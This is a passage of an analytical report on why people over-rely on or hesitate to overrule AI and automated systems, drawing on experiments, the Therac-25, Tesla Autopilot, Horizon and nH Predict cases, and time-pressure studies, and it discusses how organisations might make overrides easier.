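| What people saw | Correct AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
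| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. These readers accepted more correct answers and corrected more wrong ones. A general increase in trust or suspicion could not explain both improvements. They still left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

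A gap in a written argument is probably easier to spot than a false description of a visual pattern. This fits five earlier studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. But Cohen and colleagues also used a newer language model for the logic questions, so its explanations may have been better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports another experiment, in which neither of two types of explanation changed people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

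### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some designers interrupt people instead of informing them, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the user has given her own, or by asking her why the answer might be wrong. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions. They have reduced overreliance in several experiments, but the most effective ones often frustrated people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Managers may therefore face pressure to switch them off. These interruptions also do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce how much biased AI advice influenced judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

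Deciding first may also make people less willing to change their answer. In Cohen and colleagues' first study, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps people reject AI errors when their own answer is right, but it can also lead them to keep a wrong answer.

Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* rarely changed their minds. They switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and it was wrong. Across these disagreements, the advice gained them 139 correct answers and lost them 82, while following the AI every time would have gained 1,384 and lost 569. Answering before they saw the AI's advice may not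 explain this, because experts might distrust an AI no matter when they see its answer.

Most experiments on displays used online volunteers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. A display that fails to help a hurried volunteer might still help a specialist, although specialists may ignore good advice more often.

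### Therac-25

Experiments with volunteers cannot show how years of meaningless warnings affect people at work. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine controlled by conventional software rather than AI, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between 1985 and 1987. At least three died as a result. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

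In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays when she meant an electron beam. She quickly corrected it, but a software fault left the machine wrongly configured. It delivered an enormous dose, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. The display also indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose. She resumed treatment by pressing a single key, and the machine fired again. Three weeks later, the same message appeared during another man's treatment. Both men died, the first five months after his overdose.

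Operators had learned from experience that such messages were usually harmless. One testified that the machine often stopped for minor reasons, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The imaginary gun detector would create a similar habit, since a guard who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. Approval prompts for AI agents risk creating the same habit.

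A better message might have prevented the second burst in Tyler, though not the first, which was over before anything appeared on the screen. A clear overdose warning might also have led the hospital to stop using the machine before the next patient. The underlying faults were in the software and in the manufacturer's decision to remove hardware safeguards that earlier models had. The eventual corrections included independent hardware protection and meaningful messages. They also required operators to re-enter all the treatment settings after a dose-related stop, so they could no longer continue by pressing one key.

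### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers automatically and adjusts the car's speed to traffic, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sets aside about half of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

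NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, it had been visible for at least five seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 156 metres in five seconds. Among drivers whose response investigators could establish, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

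These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among manufacturers because Autopilot combined extensive control of the car with weak checks on the driver. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched automatic steering off, while rival systems paused and resumed by themselves. In 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off automatic steering by accident. In 55 of these that investigators examined closely, the cruise control had stayed on, and 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds. Sarter and Woods had described the same confusion among airline pilots about which automatic mode was on.

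NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, while competitors use words such as "assist". This criticism is an expert judgment, since the agency did not test the name separately from the system. The crash findings also do not show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

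When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether Tesla's recall had fixed the problem. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, which covers 3.2 million cars. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency was examining nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly when fog or other conditions impaired its cameras. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of them. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from partly redacted federal records, though the fact that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

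In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" deceptively. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" in 2024. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019 and the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, 67% responsible. The jury awarded about $243 million in damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal. The percentages divide legal fault and do not estimate how likely the driver would have been to look up if the car had monitored his eyes.

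### Display problem or user problem?

An investigator can begin by showing the original screen to people who have training similar to the user's and do not know what happened. If nearly all of them catch the error, the cause was probably the user or the conditions that day. If most of them miss it, the user was not unusually careless, but the screen may not be at fault either, because the error may be too hard to catch on any screen.

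To separate these possibilities, researchers need an improved version of the screen. They could randomly give trained and untrained people either that version or the original. If the new screen helps both groups, the display was a problem. If it helps only trained people, users needed both the information and the knowledge to use it. Researchers should also test the original layout with scores they know to be accurate. If that change alone helps, the layout was adequate and the original scores were the problem.

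Beck and colleagues found signs that users themselves contributed to the missed errors in their emissions task. Everyone had the same tables and rules, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so participants probably had the information they needed but didn't understand it.

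For Autopilot, NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers suggests that the design contributes to crashes, but Tesla buyers may drive differently from other drivers. The recall offers a better comparison because many drivers kept the same cars and received stronger alerts through an update. The most useful figure would be the number of crashes per million Autopilot miles before and after the update, counting only crashes in which a hazard was visible for at least five seconds. To calculate this, Tesla would have to record the less severe crashes that it now often misses.

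## Why staff hesitate to overrule an AI system

A reviewer with good training and a clear interface can correctly suspect that an AI system's output is wrong and still approve it. Accident investigators first studied this kind of hesitation in junior pilots who doubted a captain's decision.

### From Tenerife to crew resource management

The deadliest accident in aviation history happened on 27 March 1977 at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife. A KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog and hit a Pan Am 747 still on the runway, killing 583 people. The KLM captain was the airline's chief 747 instructor. When he first moved the throttles forward, his first officer told him they had no clearance, and he stopped. Air traffic control then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain went ahead, and this time the first officer did not object. As the aircraft accelerated,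 the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was clear of the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and the engineer did not press him.

The captain's status may explain why nobody pressed him, but a cockpit recording cannot prove it. The first officer was not simply too timid to speak, since he had corrected the captain only a minute or so earlier. Dutch investigators put more weight on ambiguous radio messages and on interference that masked a warning from the tower.

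In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The NTSB then recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews and other crew members to be assertive. Crew resource management began with this recommendation, a NASA workshop on the subject in 1979 and a course United started in 1981.

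The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents involving US airline crews between 1978 and 1990 and found that the captain was flying in more than 80% of them. Captains and first officers normally take turns flying, so the expected share is about half. The most likely explanation is that captains find it easier to correct first officers than first officers do to correct captains, although captains may also take the controls more often in bad conditions.

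In the training, first officers practise moving from hinting at a danger to stating it plainly, and captains practise asking for objections. Nobody can say precisely how many accidents the training has prevented, because accidents are so rare and so much else in aviation has changed since 1981.

### Deference to the machine and to managers

The nurses in Helmreich's account of the boy's ear surgery kept quiet because they feared a confrontation with the anaesthetist. An AI system has no rank and cannot punish anyone, so fear of confronting it does not explain why staff defer to it. They may regard it as the better expert. They may also be deferring to the managers who chose it, even if they think its output is wrong.

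Staff can defer strongly to an AI system even when no manager is involved. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI product misled even very experienced radiologists, who had no targets to meet and no patient who could sue them. But the dermatologists discussed earlier mostly kept their own answers when an AI disagreed with them, including when the AI was right.

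How far staff defer to managers depends on the consequences of an override for the person who makes it. She may have to justify it in writing, as New Zealand's doctors do for significant decisions. If she overrides the system and is wrong, her colleagues or a court may blame her more than if she had followed it and been wrong. Her employer may measure her by how closely her decisions match the system's output. She may not know whether she has the power to stop the system, or whom to ask.

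The two kinds of deference often occur together, because adopting a tool signals to hospital staff that somebody competent has examined it. But they need different remedies. Training on a system's weaknesses could help staff who trust it too much, but it would do little for those who know the output is wrong and fear for their jobs.

### When deferring is reasonable

Someone who disagrees with an accurate system is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose that an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, a person does so with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. If *n* such people all disagree with the AI, the probability that the AI is right is:

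*a*(1 − *h*)ⁿ / [*a*(1 − *h*)ⁿ + (1 − *a*)*h*ⁿ]

With people who are right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| AI's accuracy on this type of case | People who independently disagree | Probability that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 83% |
| 95% | 2 | 54% |
| 95% | 3 | 23% |
| 60% | 1 | 27% |

If a system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who is alone in doubting its output should think the system is probably right. But if it is right only 60% of the time on that type of case, she should trust her own judgment. The overall accuracy figure in a sales brochure can therefore mislead a reviewer even if it is true.

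The table also shows what a group loses when its members keep quiet. If three people each notice something odd but wait for the others to speak, each knows of only one doubt and reasonably defers to the system. If they had compared notes, they would have concluded that the system was probably wrong. The calculation exaggerates this effect if the three share the same training or the same misleading screen, because their errors are then not independent.

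Staff should sometimes check a system's output even when they believe it is probably right. If there is a 17% chance that the system is wrong, a check takes two minutes, and an error could kill someone, they should check. When staff can ask for a check without having to prove the system wrong, they will catch errors that no individual is confident enough to overrule.

### Unequal blame for disagreeing

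Legal liability gives radiologists a particular reason to go along with an AI's finding. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rates.

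In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleeding in every version. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The radiologist's risk of losing in court was therefore about 25 percentage points higher when the AI had disagreed than when it had agreed.

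Part of this difference is fair. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's correct warning has arguably been more careless than one who never received a warning. But participants may also have expected too much of the AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

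Jurors see only cases that ended badly. Hardly anyone sues when a radiologist follows a false alarm and the patient has an unnecessary scan and some anxious days. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that these incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, which leads to extra tests and higher costs for patients. This is plausible, but the mock jurors' verdicts are not evidence of how radiologists behave. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how often radiologists dismiss AI findings with and without legal risk.

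Physicians can judge each other in a similar way. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) presented participants with a lawsuit over a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. Her physician had consulted the hospital's AI system and either accepted or rejected its advice on the dose. The researchers said the hospital routinely used the system, which gave it the institution's backing as well as an expert's role. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for the medical experts whom German courts appoint.

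Grouping the average ratings by the dose that the patient received makes the effect of the AI's advice easier to see:

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

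Every group thought better of the physician when the AI had agreed, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. US adults gave ratings 0.42 points higher for either dose. German physicians rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it, but their difference for the standard dose was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Among German adults, only the difference for the standard dose was statistically significant.

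The experiment also found that when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants judged physicians who rejected it about as reasonable as those who accepted it. They gave the lowest ratings to physicians who rejected standard advice in favour of something unusual. A physician is therefore fairly safe overruling an AI to return to normal practice, but has more to fear when she overrules it based on her own reading of an unusual case. The second kind of override may matter most when her patient is unlike those the guidelines describe.

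### Who answers for the error

Outside medicine, employees often cannot predict whom their company will blame. In a 2026 survey summarised in Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should be held responsible for a serious AI error. The employee who had used the AI, the manager above that employee and the risk team were each named by roughly one leader in four. Only about one in ten held the vendor responsible, and a similar number could not decide.

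These results suggest that an employee, her manager and the risk team could each assume that one of the others is responsible. The survey covered blame, though, and not who may stop the system. A company can have a clear rule on stopping it even if its executives disagree about who should answer for the damage. It would be worse if an employee knew that she would take the blame but could not stop the system, a position that Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

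### Horizon

In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon was conventional software, not AI. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster liable for the difference.

Many sub-postmasters did not trust the figures. They called a helpline, and a number of them later told the public inquiry that helpline staff had said nobody else was having such problems. From 2005, sub-postmasters had to accept the figures at the end of each trading period before they could begin the next. The system had no button for disputing a shortfall, so anyone who wanted to contest one had to call the helpline again. The Post Office could also prosecute sub-postmasters itself, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The Post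 Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. In July 2025, the inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams concluded in the first volume of its final report that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but that the organisation had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

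Better training in how accounting software fails would not have protected a sub-postmaster who already believed the software had failed, because she had no power to override it. Deference to the software mattered more higher up, among investigators, lawyers and judges who had no direct experience of the shortfalls and took the figures as reliable. The helpline's answer also prevented sub-postmasters who doubted the software from combining their evidence. One unexplained shortfall could well be a clerk's mistake, but hundreds of similar complaints would have pointed to the software.

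### nH Predict

Staff allegedly had the authority to depart from the nH Predict algorithm but lost their jobs for doing so. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used it when managing this care for insurers.

Reporting for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman investigated the algorithm and described a patient named Walter, for whom it predicted a stay of 16.6 days. NaviHealth's assessments of her coverage repeatedly referred to the algorithm's predictions. Two days before the denial of payment, a NaviHealth medical director cited the figure again and asserted that she had recovered enough that she no longer qualified for coverage.

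NaviHealth employees told STAT that the technology was replacing their medical judgment, even for patients who obviously still needed care. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an account of the investigation, reports that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not follow the projections closely risked dismissal. *Lokken 2024.04.05 AMENDED COMPLAINT* (2024), filed by patients' representatives in a federal court in Minnesota, alleges that the companies used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed those who deviated from the projections. The complaint cites STAT's reporting, so the two sources are not independent.

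UnitedHealth and NaviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. A UnitedHealth spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the company bases coverage decisions on government criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

A policy can describe a prediction as a guide while a target based on that prediction makes it almost binding. Suppose a team has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 16.6 days each, or 1,660 days in total. If the team must stay within 1% of that total, it has 16.6 extra days to share among all its patients. A single patient who needs 17 extra days would use them up, and the team would have to offset any further extension by sending another patient home early. Such a target can discourage staff from overriding the prediction even when the policy allows it, because each extra day for one patient leaves fewer for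 their colleagues' patients.

Personnel records could settle the dispute. If the plaintiffs are right, the files should contain warnings or dismissals that mention the target. If employees were free to depart from the predictions, those who often did so on good medical grounds should have had ordinary careers. The length of stays alone would be weaker evidence, since stays might match the predictions either because the algorithm was accurate or because payment stopped on the predicted day.

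### The report on the Chinese ship

People do sometimes stop an AI error at a late stage. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air while armed personnel got ready to board it (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 2026).

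An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the system combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format.

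Officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", whom the other accounts don't mention. The story comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

No published account explains why the officials took a second look, but the circumstances suggest some reasons why they could act on what they found. The intelligence behind the report still existed, so they could check the claim against it instead of relying on their impression of the document. Someone in the chain of command had the power to halt the operation and used it while aircraft were in the air. A mistake could have led to a confrontation with China, so even a small doubt was worth pursuing. The officials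 also had not written the report, so they did not have to admit a mistake of their own.

The people preparing the operation apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they cannot have been deferring to AI as an expert. They trusted the report's format and the organisation behind it. Labelling the finding as AI-generated might have prompted an earlier check, but it might also have added to the report's authority in an organisation whose leaders want it to become "AI-first".

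One success does not show how often such checks work. A source told CNN that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and no one has counted how many were caught in time.

### What would make overrides easier

The ship suggests giving a specific person the power to stop the system. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that no important AI process should run without a named owner, who must be able to change or suspend it. Speed makes this more important. Entrepreneur relates how an employee at a large US retailer made a mistake in an AI's instructions, after which it sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. That is at least 50 a minute, so an employee who spent ten minutes looking for someone with authority would let another 500 go out. (The example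 comes from an executive at a firm that sells employee-monitoring software, and does not say whether anyone noticed early.)

A system's owner may be asleep or in a meeting when needed, so organisations could let any user pause the system and reserve the decision to reject its output for someone senior. This suits refund emails, which can wait an hour, but works much less well in emergency medicine, where a pause can also kill. Staff will not use this right if the first person to do so is reprimanded for a false alarm, so managers would have to judge a pause by what the employee knew at the time.

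Employers would have to protect staff who override an AI system from performance targets as well as discipline. If NaviHealth had promised never to punish a justified extension but kept a 1% target, employees would still have had a reason to avoid extensions. An employer could leave overrides out of the target, or require a short reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting it. Some people would then reject more correct outputs, so the employer should check a random sample of acceptances and rejections. The employer cannot guarantee what a jury will do, but lawyers can show jurors the AI's error rates. Seeing error rates made participants in the Brown experiment more lenient.

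An independent second review may protect both the patient and the reviewer, but the evidence so far concerns only the reviewer. The team behind the Brown experiment used the brain case again with 282 people. In every version, the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants found that she had failed in her duty of care. The figure was 53% when she had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

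In that scenario the second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleeding both times. Participants blamed her less for the same result when she had followed the more careful procedure. This does not show whether double reading catches more bleeding, and double reading takes more of a radiologist's time. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, adds that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem. A second person who judges the case before seeing either the AI's answer or the first reviewer's is more clearly useful for catching errors, because her disagreement is then new evidence.

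Some managers use the override rate to detect reluctance. Hvizdalova suspects rubber-stamping if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, and Janet Bastiman of the compliance software company Napier AI calls an override rate near zero a red flag. A very low rate is a good reason to investigate, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of outputs if the AI were right 99% of the time. Managers can distinguish this reviewer from someone who approves everything by planting known errors among the outputs and checking whether the reviewer rejects them.

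### Finding out which kind of deference dominates

An investigator who suspects that staff deferred, for instance to the principal at Kenwood, needs evidence that somebody had doubts. Messages to colleagues, draft objections and helpline calls can provide it, as the complaints of sub-postmasters and NaviHealth employees did.

An organisation that can run an experiment could randomly divide its reviewers into three groups and give them the same cases, including some the AI got wrong. The first group would see the AI's outputs and make official decisions under their own names. The second would see the same outputs but give confidential opinions that no manager could trace. The third would judge the cases without seeing the outputs.

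Suppose that when the AI is wrong, reviewers get 40% of cases right if their answers are official, 45% if their answers are confidential, and 80% if they don't see the AI's answer. Confidentiality has then made little difference, and most of the loss comes from seeing the AI's answer. The organisation should consider having reviewers record their own judgment before they see it. If the results are instead 40%, 75% and 80%, most reviewers can recognise the errors but are unwilling to say so officially. A course on the AI's weaknesses would do little for them, and managers should look at their own targets and at what happened to the last person who overruled the system.

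## Does time pressure make people rely on AI more?

A reviewer who is willing to overrule an AI system still needs time to work out whether it is wrong. Experiments only partly support the seemingly obvious idea that people in a hurry check less and accept more, and most of those experiments tested only one kind of time pressure, a countdown on a screen.

### Where the pressure comes from

An airport screener with five seconds to judge an X-ray of a suitcase cannot search the whole image. If a computer has marked the suitcase as safe, she has less evidence of her own to weigh against that verdict than she would if she had a minute.

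Heavy workload could cause omission errors in particular, in which people miss problems that the AI did not flag. A radiologist with 60 scans left at four in the afternoon has no deadline for any one of them, so she can spend ten minutes on a scan if she rushes another or goes home late. She will probably save her effort for scans where she expects trouble, and she may expect it mainly where the AI has flagged something. She would then look least carefully at the scans it did not flag.

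Before a system is in use, an organisation under pressure to deploy it quickly may shorten its tests, postpone training or assign one reviewer instead of the two it had planned. The reviewer may later accept wrong outputs, even without feeling hurried, because nobody has found out where the system fails.

Any of these pressures could also reduce reliance. People can read a red or green light at a glance, but typing a question to a chatbot and reading its answer can take half a minute. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) covers tasks that take less than five minutes and leaves open how complex a task must be before AI really saves time. Busy staff may ignore an optional tool if it is slow to open. If a company launches a tool too early, its staff may see so many mistakes that they stop using it.

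### Deadlines of a few seconds

Early experiments, which used simple automation rather than modern AI, mostly found that people relied on it more when hurried. *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) reported this effect. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

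Greater reliance is not always overreliance, because people with plenty of time often reject good advice, and a deadline can lead them to accept it.

Later work on luggage screening found less benefit. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance with and without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only people who had no aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either case, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

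The main results of this work are about performance, which can fall because people ignore good advice or because they search badly. Some researchers nevertheless cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when short of time. A follow-up, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), measured the search directly. Its 45 novices could see only the part of the suitcase under a small window that they moved with the mouse. Those with five seconds per image detected fewer weapons than those with ten, and they uncovered less of the suitcases that contained no weapon. The aid, which was right 85% of the time, made performance slightly worse overall.

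People can also be too rushed to use automation that would help them. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people match missiles to missions on a simulator. Participants could press a button to get an acceptable but imperfect plan. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds that participants would use the button more (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Yet several said afterwards that they should have pressed it after the change but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best result in the rushed version came from someone who accepted the automatic plan and then improved it slightly.

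*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) still described people's response to AI assistance under time pressure as an open question.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, with a real AI model. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with the AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

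The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. They looked for cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. By this measure, the countdown did not make automation bias more frequent.

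It did make the experts give the AI's estimate more weight. The researchers calculated the weight from the expert's first estimate *I*, the AI's estimate *A* and the final estimate *F*:

weight = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In this example, that increase would move the final estimate 2.4 percentage points closer to the AI's.

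In the cases where the AI misled the experts, their average error also grew with the countdown, from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that hurried experts moved closer to the AI is stronger than the evidence that this led to worse mistakes. Across all the images, the AI made the experts more accurate. Under the countdown, their average error was 12.2 points with AI and 15.3 without it.

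The 7% figure is also less certain than it looks. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some experts may have crossed the 25% line only because people's judgments vary from one fortnight to the next. The researchers also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because of a countdown from ten.

### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

The largest of these studies, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

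Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was told to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was told to answer incorrectly. Shaw and Nave call uncritically adopting an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

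In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Late answers counted as wrong. Everyone did one puzzle without the chatbot. In the table, "frequent users" are people who opened the chatbot at least twice.

| Share of puzzles solved | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who used the chatbot once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
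| Frequent users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit reduced accuracy in every row, but it did not make people open the chatbot more often. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without. Those who opened it followed wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without. They also followed right answers less often, 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without, perhaps because some ran out of time while reading. The difference between the limit's effects on following right and wrong answers was not statistically significant.

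The table also suggests that relying on a chatbot makes more sense for people in a hurry. Without a time limit, a frequent user would do better than someone working alone if the chatbot were right on more than about 44% of puzzles. With the limit, 35% would be enough, because people working alone do much worse. These are rough estimates, since frequent users chose to use the chatbot and may differ from other people. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave says more generally that surrendering to an AI makes sense when it is right.

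### Did the limit triple the odds of following faulty AI?

Some press coverage claims that it did. The claim probably comes from an analysis that combines all three experiments and reports an odds ratio of 3.19. That analysis compares people who followed a wrong answer from the chatbot with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. It leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

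The paper gives enough information to reconstruct approximate shares for all three outcomes when people consulted a faulty chatbot:

| Outcome | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong | 6% | 14% |

The ratio of the first row to the second rises from about 4 to about 13, which is where the tripling comes from. But the share of people who followed the wrong answer rose by only about four percentage points. The bigger change was that people who rejected the chatbot's answer had less time to find the right one. (The second experiment's own figure for following wrong answers under the limit is 72%, not 80%, perhaps because the two analyses treat late answers differently.)

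Even the odds ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88. The press's version of the claim is therefore wrong. It would be accurate to say that the time limit made people much less likely to correct the chatbot successfully.

The right remedy depends on why people under time pressure rely on the AI. A warning about the AI's errors might help if haste made them more trusting, but people who doubt the answer and cannot work out a better one in 30 seconds need more time, or a way to pass the case to someone who has it.

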